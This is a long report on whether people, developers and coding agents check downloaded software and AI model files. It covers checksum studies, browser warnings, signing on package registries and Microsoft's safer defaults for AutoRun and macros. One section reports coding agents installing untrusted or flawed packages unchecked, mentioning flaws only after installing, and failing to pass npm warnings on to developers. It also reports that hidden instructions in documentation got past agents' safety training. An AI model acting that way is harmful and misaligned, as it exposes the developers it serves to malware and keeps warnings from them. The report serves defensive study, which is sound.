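The consent form is a more serious problem. Participants learned from it that they were taking part in research, so they may have assumed that a university had made sure the program was safe. The researchers could have asked their ethics board to waive the form but kept it to see whether it would attract people. They argue that the form proved nothing, because an attacker could have written the same one. The program came from a privately registered website with no link to the university, and the university's own site didn't mention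 the project.

That is a good reply to the question of what an attacker could get away with, but it is weaker support for the paper's claim that users attach no significant economic value to their security. Someone who believed a university was behind the program wasn't knowingly selling access to their computer for a dollar. On forums where workers discuss tasks, people rated this one as legitimate because it paid on time and antivirus software hadn't flagged the program. They had looked for signs of safety, but neither of these showed that the program was safe.

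### Who uses a checksum

The Mechanical Turk workers had nothing to compare the program with, but many websites publish a checksum beside a download. Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues (2018) surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American internet users for *Towards Usable Checksums* to find out how many people use these checksums. Among those with a computer, 71 percent downloaded programs from places where someone could have tampered with the files, such as developers' websites and file-sharing networks. Only 1.7 percent, or about 30 people, checked the integrity of what they downloaded.

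The researchers also showed people pictures of checksums on download pages and asked what they would do with them. Only 5.2 percent chose the right answer from a list, while 18.2 percent said they would stop the download and look for something else. A checksum on the page might drive away more than three times as many people as would use it, though what people say they would do may not match what they do.

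Part of the problem is how websites provide checksums. Of the 20 download pages that Cherubini and colleagues examined, only six explained what the checksum was for or how to use it. Five offered only outdated types of checksum, and nine kept the checksum on the same server as the program, where an attacker could replace both.

### Comparing 64 characters by eye

The same researchers tested 40 students in a laboratory in Lausanne. Each student downloaded four programs, ran a command supplied in the instructions, and compared the resulting 64-character checksum with the one on the website. For the third program, the researchers had changed the middle 44 characters and left the first and last ten unchanged. Fifteen students, or 38 percent, missed the difference. The 12 who already knew about checksums did no better, though the group was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

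Eye-tracking showed why some students missed the false checksum. Students looked most often at the first quarter of a checksum and less often at each later quarter. On the three genuine checksums, those who later caught the false one spent an average of 15.6 seconds looking, compared with 4.0 seconds for those who missed it. Thorough students typically had to look back and forth between the two windows about ten times.

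An ordinary tampered file would fool far fewer people than one made to match part of the real checksum, because the chance that even its first two characters match is 1 in 256. To match ten characters at each end, an attacker has to keep making small changes to the malicious file until all 20 match by chance. Each character has 16 possible values, so this takes about 16<sup>20</sup> attempts, or roughly a million billion billion. Meylan, Cherubini and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification*, cite estimates that this would cost between $610,000 and $16 billion. Matching only the first ten characters is cheap, since it takes about a trillion attempts, and they think it would work nearly as well because people look so little at the end.

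People who use secure messaging apps face a similar task. To make sure nobody is intercepting their messages, they can compare fingerprints, which are short strings computed from their cryptographic keys. Cherubini and colleagues summarise three experiments. In 2009, Hsiao and colleagues found that 436 participants struggled with long strings. In 2016, Dechand and colleagues tested six ways of writing a fingerprint on 1,047 people. The usual format, which checksums also use, was among the easiest to attack, and people missed more than a tenth of the near-matches. In 2017, Tan and colleagues tested eight formats on 661 people and concluded that software should do the comparison whenever security is paramount.

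The students in Lausanne missed far more than a tenth, perhaps because comparing checksums was only one of their several tasks. A checksum on a download page is easier to compare automatically than a fingerprint, because fingerprints usually reach people by a separate route, such as a phone call.

### Four months of automatic checking

The Lausanne researchers built an extension for the Chrome browser that finds the checksum on a download page, computes the downloaded file's checksum, and compares the two. It processed about 115 megabytes a second on a 2014 laptop, so it would check a five-gigabyte model in less than a minute.

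Meylan and colleagues then had 134 students use the extension on their own computers for four months. The extension showed the result of each check to 59 of them, chosen at random. For the other 75, it only recorded what they did.

The participants downloaded 17,400 files. Only 17 of these, about one in a thousand, came with a checksum that the extension could verify, and all 17 matched. The study therefore can't show how many attacks such a tool would stop, but it does show that automatic checking achieves little when publishers don't provide checksums. Bernard, Coudert and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Usage of Checksums for Web Downloads*, collected 277 web pages with checksums and found that a noticeable share of the checksums didn't match their files, so a tool that checked them all would raise false alarms. Hubs that compute a checksum for every upload avoid both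 missing and incorrect checksums.

The extension sometimes showed participants a question as they browsed. One question, shown after some visits to a page with a checksum, was whether they had noticed the checksum. In 28 of 35 answers, they hadn't. Only one answer explained roughly what a checksum was for. Another question was what they would do with a file before opening it, and in 124 of 155 answers they said they would open it straight away. Four answers mentioned an antivirus scan. One person said they would compare checksums, but only if they didn't trust the developer.

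At the end, the researchers asked everyone to install two programs, one of which had a false checksum. For people who saw its messages, the extension deleted that file, warned that it might have been corrupted, and offered a link labelled "Download again (dangerous)". Of the 48 people who received this warning, 12 (25 percent) stopped. The paper also reports this result as 10.3 percent, by dividing the same 12 people by all 117 who did the task, including 69 who saw no warning. All but four of those 69 installed the program, and the four had misunderstood the instructions.

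The warning made some difference, but three-quarters of the people who saw it went ahead, most of them because they said they trusted the university. Their trust was justified, since the researchers had staged the situation. The result may therefore overstate how readily they would ignore the same warning about a stranger's file.

### Warnings that people obey

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how often people clicked past browser warnings when no researcher had given them a task. They used anonymised records from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share data with the browsers' makers. The records covered more than 25 million warnings about websites that spread malware, phishing, and website certificates.

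| Warning | Setting | Share who went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware | Everyday browsing | 7.2% |
| Firefox, phishing | Everyday browsing | 9.1% |
| Chrome, phishing | Everyday browsing | 18.0% |
| Chrome, malware | Everyday browsing | 23.2% |
| Firefox, certificate | Everyday browsing | 33.0% |
| Chrome, certificate | Everyday browsing | 70.2% |
| Checksum extension, warning only | Laboratory, 40 students | 60% |
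| Checksum extension, file deleted | Final task of the field study, 48 people | 75% |

Most people heeded full-page malware and phishing warnings, which were almost never wrong. Certificate warnings were much less reliable because browsers often couldn't distinguish an attack from a harmless site with incorrect settings.

Much of the large gap in how often Firefox and Chrome users clicked past certificate warnings may have causes other than the warnings' wording and layout. By default, Firefox remembered that a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome warned again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. In Firefox, they see two warnings and click past one, or 50 percent. In Chrome, the same person sees ten and clicks past nine, or 90 percent. Chrome also didn't let people bypass warnings on some important sites, which Akhawe and Felt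 estimate could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Earlier laboratory studies made users look much more careless. In a study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt discuss, 72 to 80 percent of participants clicked past a certificate warning on their bank's website. But more than 40 percent said that the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The students in Lausanne may have been influenced in the same way.

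Turning back from a web page is also easier than giving up a program one has chosen. The closest evidence on downloads is a blog post by a Microsoft employee, cited by Akhawe and Felt, which put the share of users who clicked through Internet Explorer's warning about malicious downloads below 5 percent. That is a company's figure for its own product, but an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues offers independent support. Redesigning the warning to highlight the most important information halved the rate at which people installed potentially malicious apps.

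People start to ignore warnings if they see too many of them. In the Lausanne laboratory, the 60 percent of participants who ignored the extension most often said they dismissed all pop-ups on web pages because these were too frequent and often irrelevant or even scams. If a model scanner flagged most harmless files, as Fickling did in Pradhan and colleagues' test, people would learn to dismiss its warnings too.

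One student suggested a more frightening message, but that could backfire. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of research on human behaviour in cybersecurity, describes fear as a major reason people download malware, because attackers scare them with fake warnings. Several students in Lausanne thought a warning in the browser's own window would have worked better than one on the page, where anyone can put a message.

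### Feeling protected by antivirus software

Christin and colleagues also used the names of running programs to estimate how many participants had security software. Up to 766 of the 965 computers had some, and at least 158 had malware. Malware was more common on computers with security software (17.6 percent) than on those without it (11.6 percent).

The paper suggests that this is risk compensation, which the economist Sam Peltzman applied to car safety in 1975. Drivers who feel better protected may drive faster, which offsets some of the protection. People with antivirus software may likewise download things they would otherwise avoid.

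Other explanations fit the numbers equally well. Some people install antivirus software because they have already had an infection. Some malware also poses as security software, and because the researchers had only program names, they thought they had probably counted some of it as genuine. That would have put computers with fake antivirus software in the protected group, along with any other malware on them.

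The field study in Lausanne allows a fairer comparison because the researchers randomly chose which participants saw the extension's messages. Participants who saw them rated the security of their computers at 5.0 out of 7, against 4.3 for those who did not, even though the extension had verified only six of their downloads in four months. They had little reason to feel safer. However, there is no evidence that they took more risks, and they took fewer in the final task.

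Antivirus software can also mislead people when it gives no warning. One student in the laboratory would have kept the corrupted file had they been at home, because the website seemed trustworthy and the antivirus program hadn't reported a threat. Someone could make the same mistake with the "No issue" label on a model file.

### People who run AI models at home

No published study appears to measure how often people check AI model files. The closest research describes who these people are and what other risks they take.

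*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run models on their own computers. Members wanted privacy, reliability, freedom from censorship and a chance to experiment. The main deterrents included a steep learning curve, due partly to fragmented software. People who value privacy have a reason to care about malware, but those already struggling with the software may not welcome the extra step of checking files.

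They may also be more technically skilled than most, but that doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users clicked past 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users. Linux users may reasonably worry less about malware written for Windows, but phishing works equally well on any system. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people with more technical skill may be more willing to take risks.

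Curiosity may matter too. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of 906 people who used AI chat systems at least weekly. A quarter had tried to get around a system's restrictions out of curiosity or for entertainment. The malicious GGUF files of November 2026 were labelled as "uncensored" models, which would appeal to the same people.

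There is better evidence about how people set up their runtimes. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) found 320,102 AI-related services that anyone on the internet could reach, including 155,423 copies of Ollama. Many of the services let strangers carry out sensitive operations without logging in. This suggests that many people who run models leave basic protections off, but companies may run many of these services, since Amazon's data centres alone hosted 88,257 of them.

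People who don't inspect a file may instead judge it by its popularity. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes experiments that inflated the number of stars on GitHub projects and the download counts on PyPI, the main site for Python packages. Neither change led to more downloads. This is mildly reassuring, since attackers inflated the download count of the fake OpenAI model in May 2026. But the experiments made only modest changes to one number at a time, whereas the fake model also reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The paper's underlying theory also predicts that popularity most influences people who can't judge quality themselves, and developers can look at a package's code.

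### Not knowing, not caring and being unable

People may skip a check because they don't know about it, don't think it is worth the trouble, or can't do it properly. The experiments include examples of all three reasons, which call for different remedies.

Most of the Americans in the 2018 survey didn't know what a checksum was, so they can't have decided against using one. A line of advice on a download page probably wouldn't be enough to teach them. After a 50-minute session spent largely on checksums, 26 of the 40 students in Lausanne still couldn't explain the purpose of checking a file's integrity.

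Most of the Mechanical Turk workers knew the danger and ran the program anyway, so telling them about it again would have achieved little. They may still have cared about security. Some trusted the apparent research project, and others may have judged the risk too small to matter, which Herley would consider reasonable. Most users obeyed browser warnings about malware and phishing, which people who didn't care about security at all would have ignored.

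The students who missed the altered checksum had the right command and were explicitly told to compare the checksums. They failed because people are bad at comparing long strings, which software can do without mistakes.

The teacher with LM Studio could have all three difficulties. She may not know that a model can be malicious, she has little to gain from a five-minute check, and she couldn't interpret most of what is in the file. A clear warning from a program she already trusts would require the least from her, if such warnings were rare and nearly always right. But the program can only warn her about what it detects.

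## Whether developers and their coding agents check the models they use

Developers have more ways to check a model than the teacher with LM Studio, and more reason to. A check they write into their own program also runs automatically every time.

The best evidence on what developers and their coding agents do comes from public source code. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the names, or 22 percent, in a total of 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

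### How developers load flagged models

To see whether developers checked these models in any way before using them, the researchers analysed a smaller set of 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test code. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same marker and turned each file into a graph. Points in the graph stand for pieces of code, such as a function call or an "if" statement, and lines between them show where values go and which conditions control which steps. The researchers then used an algorithm to search the graphs for patterns that recurred around the marker.

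It found 809 patterns, or 195 after the researchers removed those contained in larger ones. In some, the developer passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it. In others, the developer first stores the name in a variable or passes it through a function they wrote. In still others, the program loads the model only if some condition holds. A check would belong there, but the conditions concerned practical matters, such as whether the computer already had a copy. None of the patterns included comparing a checksum, verifying a signature or otherwise confirming where the model came from.

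Some developers may still check models in ways the study would miss. An algorithm that looks for common patterns will miss a check that only a few projects make. The researchers also simplified the graphs by removing most text strings, so a fixed revision, which a developer writes as a string, would have disappeared. A company may scan models before its developers can use them, which wouldn't show up in the code. A developer who saw a warning on Hugging Face and chose another model wouldn't be in the sample.

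A flagged model is also not necessarily malicious. The most common one, found in 976 places, is a test model from Hugging Face that projects mainly use to test their own software automatically. The list also includes YOLO11, an image-recognition model from its maker's own account. The most common model other than test models is the text classifier with 655,000 downloads, which appears in 449 repositories. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code.

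They also found 553 places where a project loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the problem Protect AI had found. In 272 of these, the developer used a function that the paper treats as having no protection against harmful pickle files. In 261, the developer had left out or switched off an available protection. The other 20 involved Keras and TensorFlow models.

PyTorch and Transformers now have safer defaults, so leaving a protection out matters less, and the figure of 261 probably includes some projects that are safe with up-to-date software. Developers had explicitly turned on trust_remote_code in 48 places, which is a clearer sign of risk because this setting lets the model repository's own Python files run.

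Developers get more help checking ordinary software packages than checking models. Nguyen and colleagues mention npm audit and Dependabot, which warn when a project depends on a package with a known flaw. They also mention lockfiles, which can record each package's checksum so that the installer rejects a file that doesn't match. They found no mature equivalent for models.

### Signing when nobody has to

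Package registries, the sites that distribute software components, have used signatures for much longer than model hubs. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how many publishers signed their work and whether the signatures were valid. The table shows the results for 2023.

| Registry | What it distributes | Rule on signing | Signed | Valid, of those signed |
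|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Packaged programs | Optional, with its own signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Discouraged, then removed in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Almost nobody signed where signing was optional. The registries differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that Maven Central's rule caused the difference, but a gap this large is hard to explain otherwise. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no increase in signing after well-known attacks on software suppliers, such as the SolarWinds attack of 2020, or after governments and industry bodies recommended it.

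Publishers on Hugging Face could sign individual changes to a repository. They signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes that the researchers examined, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Hugging Face didn't publish the signers' keys, so users couldn't verify a signature themselves and had to trust the label on the website. These figures predate OpenSSF's 2025 standard for signing whole models.

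PyPI dropped support for PGP signatures in May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) explains that publishers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in three years, using 1,069 different keys. PGP requires each publisher to look after a long-lived key and make its public half easy to find. About 30 percent of the keys weren't on the major public keyservers, and only 36 percent of all the keys could support a meaningful check. Even if those keys had made every signature, they would have covered only 0.3 percent of the files uploaded.

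Some developers objected. Barker (2023) agreed that the system had major problems but wanted PyPI to keep it until a replacement was ready. One participant in the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* argued that some publishers had wanted to sign but held back because PyPI's administrators had hinted for years that they would drop the feature. If so, the low numbers were partly due to the administrators' lack of commitment to the feature.

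Docker's experience is more informative about the people who download. Docker distributes container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. In 2015 it introduced Docker Content Trust, which let publishers sign images and users verify them. When Docker (2025) announced in July 2025 that it would retire the system, fewer than 0.05 percent of image downloads used it. Docker later set the final shutdown for 8 December 2026.

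Docker had signed its own official images, so a shortage of signatures can't fully explain why few users checked them. Users had to turn the check on themselves, and an ordinary download never contacted the service that held the signatures. Some of Docker's signing certificates were due to expire from August 2025, and users' computers had stored copies that didn't refresh. Docker warned the few users who had turned the check on that downloads of official images would start to fail, and told them to turn it off.

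### Why neither side bothered

Signing a package is extra work for the publisher, and it benefits other people, few of whom will notice. Signing is also easy to get wrong. On Maven Central, problems with public keys accounted for more than 99 percent of invalid signatures in 2023. Starting seems to be the hardest part, because Schorlemmer and colleagues found that publishers who had signed a package once tended to keep signing it.

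Verification works for users only if most publishers sign their releases. A user who accepted only signed releases from Docker Hub in 2023 would have had to reject 99 percent of that year's releases. Publishers could reasonably argue that signing was pointless while nobody verified the signatures.

Maven Central's rule got publishers to sign their packages, but probably few users verified the signatures. More than a quarter of the signatures from 2023 failed the researchers' checks. Over half of these failures involved keys that had since expired, some of which may have worked when the package came out. However, 12 percent of all signatures failed for other reasons, mainly missing or faulty keys. If many users had been verifying signatures, they would probably have complained and publishers would have fixed the problem.

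Sigstore, which ties signatures to a login, removes most of the trouble with keys. But easier signing doesn't give users a reason to run a separate verification command. LWN lists drawbacks of Sigstore, including its dependence on a few login providers.

### What download tools check on their own

Checksums have done much better than signatures wherever software compares them automatically, without users having to know what a checksum is. During an ordinary download, Docker computes a checksum for each part of an image as it arrives and rejects any part that doesn't match, according to its source code on Code Climate. Podman, a similar tool, does the same. Red Hat's support page *Can't pull container images from undercloud because of digest mismatch* shows Podman refusing an image and stopping an installation.

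Ollama also checks downloads automatically. A Chinese copy of its documentation from March 2025, *概括*, lists "verifying sha256 digest" among the messages shown during every model download. Ollama gets the expected checksum from the server that supplies the model, so the check catches damaged files but not cases where the server has named the wrong file. In a 2026 forum thread, *Site problem for ollama pull*, a short label on Hugging Face still pointed to version 5 of a model, so a user who wanted version 6 got the older file, which would have passed the check.

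The checking code can have flaws too. Mondoo's *CVE 2024 37032* describes one in versions of Ollama before 0.1.34. Ollama used the checksum to find a model on the disk but didn't confirm that the checksum was 64 valid characters, so it could accept text that pointed to a different folder.

Hugging Face's own download tool appears to check less by default. Its documentation, *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, describes the download command without mentioning a checksum or signature check. Users can request a fixed revision or list the files before downloading. In another forum thread, *Solving Interrupted Downloads of Large Models on Hugging Face*, an error message shows that the tool rejected an incomplete file because its size was wrong. A size check can detect an interrupted download, but not a replacement file of the same size. To compare checksums, users have to know about a separate command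 and run it.

The tool has the information it needs to check a file. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the hub already supplied a SHA-256 checksum for large files, which the library used to recognise the version it had stored. The hub's newer storage system splits files into pieces and identifies each by a checksum. Hugging Face's *File Reconstruction* explains that a program "can" validate the whole file after reassembling it, so whoever writes the program decides whether to do so.

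Other projects can build stricter checks from the same information. LocalAI, another runtime, maintains its list of models with a script, a copy of which appears under the title *check and update*. The script checks whether Hugging Face's scanners have flagged a model and stops if they have. Otherwise it fetches the model's checksum from the hub. The maintainers run this check once for everyone who uses the list.

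### Coding agents that install things

Many developers now leave downloads to a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads a project's files and runs commands for the developer. Hugging Face's download tool detects when an agent is using it and adjusts its output. The company also offers files with instructions for agents on how to use the tool. An agent can find, download and load a model before the developer has looked at the model's page.

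*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested whether coding agents check what they install. Bagmar and Saraf created small Python projects whose setup files contained a trap, such as a misspelled package name, and told agents to install everything the project needed, without mentioning security. They tested seven language models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model access to the computer and control which commands need approval. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing, because a package can run code during installation.

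The table adds up the results for all nine combinations of model and harness that they tested.

| Problem in the setup files | Caught before installing |
|---|---|
| Letters swapped in a name on the project's package list | 270 of 270 (100%) |
| Obvious misspelling of a name | 268 of 270 (99%) |
| Plausible alternative spelling, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 (80%) |
| Package from an untrusted source (four tests) | 127 of 360 (35%) |
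| Version with a known security flaw | 0 of 270 (0%) |

Agents are better than people at noticing wrong characters. The students in Lausanne missed an altered checksum 38 percent of the time, though their task was different and harder. But most agents installed packages from sources they had no reason to trust. Almost a third of the passing runs with untrusted sources came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness, which passed all 40 of its runs.

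The harness mattered as much as the model. In one of the tests with an untrusted source, Opus 4.8 passed all 10 runs in Claude Code but 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, on an identical project. In another, a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed all 10 runs in Claude Code and passed all 10 in Copilot CLI. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent with a strong model will be careful.

The models could describe the same flaws when asked, so ignorance doesn't explain their failures with flawed versions. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaws in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installing the package. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Singla and colleagues of 117,062 dependency changes in real projects, in which agents chose versions with known flaws 2.46 percent of the time, compared with 1.64 percent for people.

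Warnings don't always reach the developer either. npm, the installer for JavaScript packages, prints a warning after installing one with a known flaw. In a separate test with 20 such packages, Opus 4.8 relayed the warning every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so once. A warning on a model's page on a hub could also fail to reach the developer if an agent is the one reading it.

Language models also sometimes invent package names. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) notes that attackers can register names that models often make up, so that when a model later makes the same mistake, it installs the attacker's package. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

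Bagmar and Saraf tested packages, and agents may treat models differently, but there is some reason to expect similar weaknesses. A fake model typically has a believable name and comes from the wrong account, so it is more like the untrusted sources that agents missed than the misspellings they caught. Pradhan and colleagues' attacks on scanners also worked only if the victim followed instructions on the model's page, and people often use agents to follow setup instructions.

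### Whether agents could do the checking

An agent could do most of the checks that people skip. It can compare two checksums without losing its place, run the signing tool, and read the two or three Python files that come with a typical custom model. A check that takes almost none of the developer's time can be worthwhile even at the very low risk in Herley's calculation.

Coding agents check better when told to. When Bagmar and Saraf asked Sonnet 4.6 to compare every package version with known flaws, it refused a flawed version in all ten runs, up from two without the instruction. OpenAI's coding agents never noticed a hidden untrusted source until they were told to examine names and sources, after which they caught it in 93 percent of runs. But the same instructions didn't change how they handled flawed versions. The developer therefore has to know which danger to name, and many people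 who skip checks don't know this.

An agent also reads text that an attacker may have written. In a study by Qu and colleagues, which Bagmar and Saraf discuss, well-defended agents never obeyed openly malicious instructions. When the researchers hid the same harmful code in documentation that the agents reused, it got past the models' safety training 11.6 to 33.5 percent of the time. Similarly, an agent verifying a model's signature could take the expected signer's address from a fake model's page, as a first-time user might.

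For these reasons, Bagmar and Saraf recommend a fixed program that checks names, sources and versions before any installation, whatever the agent has concluded. They report that this closes most of the gap. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that blocks outdated versions even earlier, when the agent adds a package to the project's list, because some files cause downloads without any install command.

A similar program for models could enforce the kind of policy that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends to organisations. The agent could read any custom code the policy allowed and explain it to the developer. None of the four harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested came with an automatic check even for packages, so developers who want one have to add it themselves.

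## Whether safer defaults work better than advice and warnings

Few people turn on a check that a product leaves off, as Docker found with signatures. A vendor can instead change the default, which applies when the user does nothing. Microsoft changed the defaults for two features that attackers abused, AutoRun in Windows and macros in Office, and researchers counted attacks before and after each change.

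### AutoRun on USB drives

AutoRun let a disc or drive specify a program for Windows to start when someone connected it. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) explains that the feature was meant to make life easier by running code from a USB drive without asking first. Some versions of Windows showed a menu instead, and malware added its own entry, labelled "Open folder to view files". An infected computer copied the malware to every drive plugged into it, and each drive could infect the next computer.

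Windows 7 came with a safer default that let only CDs and DVDs use AutoRun. In November 2009 Microsoft offered the same change for the older Windows XP and Vista, but users had to find it on Microsoft's website and install it. In February 2011 the company began distributing it through Windows Update. This made less difference at first than it seemed, because XP still listed the update as optional, as Sean (2011) pointed out in *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. Microsoft later made it install automatically. According to Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues (2011) in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, more than 500 million computers had installed it. Anyone who preferred the old behaviour could download a tool to restore it.

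Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) and Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* report that infections by malware that could spread through AutoRun fell after the update.

| Version of Windows | When it got the safer default | Infection rate, January to May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| XP, Service Pack 3 | February 2011 | Down 62% |
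| Vista, Service Pack 1 | February 2011 | Down 68% |
| Vista, Service Pack 2 | February 2011 | Down 82% |
| XP, Service Pack 2 | Never, because support had ended | Little change |
| Windows 7 | Built in from the start | Little change |

The last two rows make this unusually good evidence, because infections should have fallen on those versions too if antivirus software had improved or criminals had lost interest. Windows 7 had less room to improve, since it already had the lowest rate, but that doesn't apply to the unsupported version of XP.

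A larger figure from the same period is less reliable. The Register reports that monthly infections fell from a peak of about 1.8 million in June 2010 to just over 400,000 in May 2011. The peak came eight months before the automatic update, so some of that fall may have had other causes. It also came seven months after Microsoft put the optional version on its website. Both releases contained the same software, and the main difference was whether users had to download it themselves.

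All these figures come from Microsoft, and they don't show how each computer was infected. Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the security advisory 967940 update*, conceded that the company probably couldn't find this out. Microsoft counted infections by types of malware that could use AutoRun, but many of these could also spread in other ways. The worm Conficker, for example, could also exploit a flaw in Windows or guess passwords.

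The new default also helped people whose security software was already blocking infections. Computerworld reports that attempted infections fell on their computers too, because fewer infected machines were trying to spread malware. By Herley's calculation, it is rational for the teacher with LM Studio to ignore such benefits to others, but a vendor that sets the default for everyone can take them into account.

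Microsoft had waited partly because AutoRun had legitimate uses. Some companies sold USB drives that relied on it to start their software, and Shostack describes a transition of nearly two years in which they adapted. Microsoft did not change AutoRun for CDs and DVDs because it had seen no malware that used AutoRun on those discs.

### Macros in Office files

A macro is a small program inside a document. It might update a spreadsheet or steal a password. Office already blocked macros in files from the internet until the user agreed to run them, but agreeing was easy. According to a Microsoft notice in AskWoody's *Microsoft rolls out macro blocking again*, a user could enable them by clicking a button on a bar above the document. Attackers wrote documents that told people to click the button.

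In 2022 Microsoft removed the button that let users run macros in Office files from the internet. Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to downloaded files, and five Office programs on Windows now block macros in files that have it. Users see a security warning with a "Learn More" link instead. They can still run the macros by removing the label in the file's properties, but this takes several steps.

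Wolfe, who writes about Microsoft Access, notes that the default block on Office macros from the web began to reach users on 12 April 2022 and that Microsoft then quietly reversed it. The company said it was responding to feedback. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* gives 27 July as the date blocking resumed.

In the most quoted measurement, Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that attackers' use of macros in email attachments fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. For VBA macros, the main kind, Computer Weekly reports a drop from just under 70 campaigns in October to just over 21 in June. Microsoft's default blocking of macros had reached only some users, and only in the last few months of this period, so it can't have directly caused the whole fall. Attackers may have moved early because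 Microsoft announced the change in February. The previous October, it had also announced a block on an older kind of Excel macro.

A few large criminal groups also affect these counts. Proofpoint attributes a jump in Excel macros in March 2022 mainly to the group that spread the Emotet malware. If that group had been inactive that spring, the figures would have fallen whatever Microsoft did.

Later figures are more convincing. IBM recorded 93 percent fewer spam emails with VBA macro documents in 2023, and almost none after late March. Proofpoint's researchers told Computer Weekly that macros had barely appeared in the campaigns they saw in the first months of that year.

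However, the macro figures count attacks, while the AutoRun figures count infected computers. The macro figures show that criminals largely gave up on macros, but not that fewer people became victims.

### Where the attackers went

In 2011, some attackers found other ways to spread malware by USB drive. Faulhaber and colleagues report a sharp rise that spring in attacks on a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts, which the Stuxnet worm had used to spread by USB drive. But attacks on all software flaws made up only about 6 percent of the infections they analysed from the first half of 2011, while AutoRun accounted for 43 percent. Microsoft had also fixed the shortcut flaw in 2010, so these attacks worked only on computers without the update.

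After the macro change, attackers needed files that could start a program without Office. They turned to shortcuts, which open another program when clicked, and to container files such as ISO and RAR, which hold other files. Containers also helped attackers because Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but often not on the documents inside, so Office treated those documents as if they had not come from the internet.

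Proofpoint found that campaigns using container or shortcut files increased by nearly 175 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using shortcut files alone increased by 1,675 percent, though from a low starting point. These percentages don't show whether the total number of attacks fell. If there were 38 container and shortcut campaigns for every 100 macro campaigns at the start, their increase would have offset the entire decrease in macro campaigns.

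No single file type took over. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals trying one method after another and copying whatever worked for others. IBM's researchers saw some use OneNote files and web pages that assemble a malicious file inside the victim's browser. This at least made attacks more expensive to run, because a method that used to last years might now last months.

### Persuading people to paste a command

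ClickFix attacks have since become the most common method, and they don't require the victim to open a file. A web page shows a fake error message or a fake test to prove that the visitor is human. The page copies a command to the clipboard and tells the visitor to press a few keys, which open the Windows Run box, paste in the command and run it. Netskope's *ClickFix* explains that this gets past email filters and defences against malicious downloads because people run the command themselves.

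Security companies now put ClickFix at around half of the attacks they handle, though each counts something different. ClickFix accounted for 47 percent of the 2025 cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team identified how an attacker first got in, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). Blackpoint Cyber's *Defending What Attackers Already Trust* (2026) attributes more than half of the company's identifiable incidents to ClickFix and similar fake tests. *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ClickFix was the leading way to deliver malware between March and May 2026. It still ranked first worldwide in Netskope's late October ranking, although detections had dropped 31 percent from the previous period.

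If a vendor closes off other routes of attack, the remaining route's share rises even if the number of victims stays the same or falls. A share of half therefore doesn't mean that attacks have doubled. ClickFix also spread about two years after Microsoft blocked macros, so the block can't be the only cause.

Apple tried to counter ClickFix with a 2026 update that made macOS scan commands people paste into Terminal, the program for typing commands, and warn them if one looks malicious. Palmer reports that attackers soon began sending Mac users to Script Editor, another Apple program that can run commands. ReliaQuest, the firm whose research he describes, recommends training staff not to paste commands at all, but it also suggests that organisations restrict the Run box. This restriction doesn't inconvenience office workers who never use the Run box, and it doesn't rely on them remembering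 the training.

The benefit of restricting AutoRun lasted better than the benefit of restricting macros, probably because AutoRun could infect a computer without anyone being persuaded to do anything. Once Microsoft restricted it, attackers needed an unpatched flaw or a person's cooperation. Macro attacks already relied on persuading someone to click a button, so attackers could write new instructions for opening a shortcut or running a command instead. Macro attacks took more effort after the change, but there is no good evidence that it reduced the number of victims.

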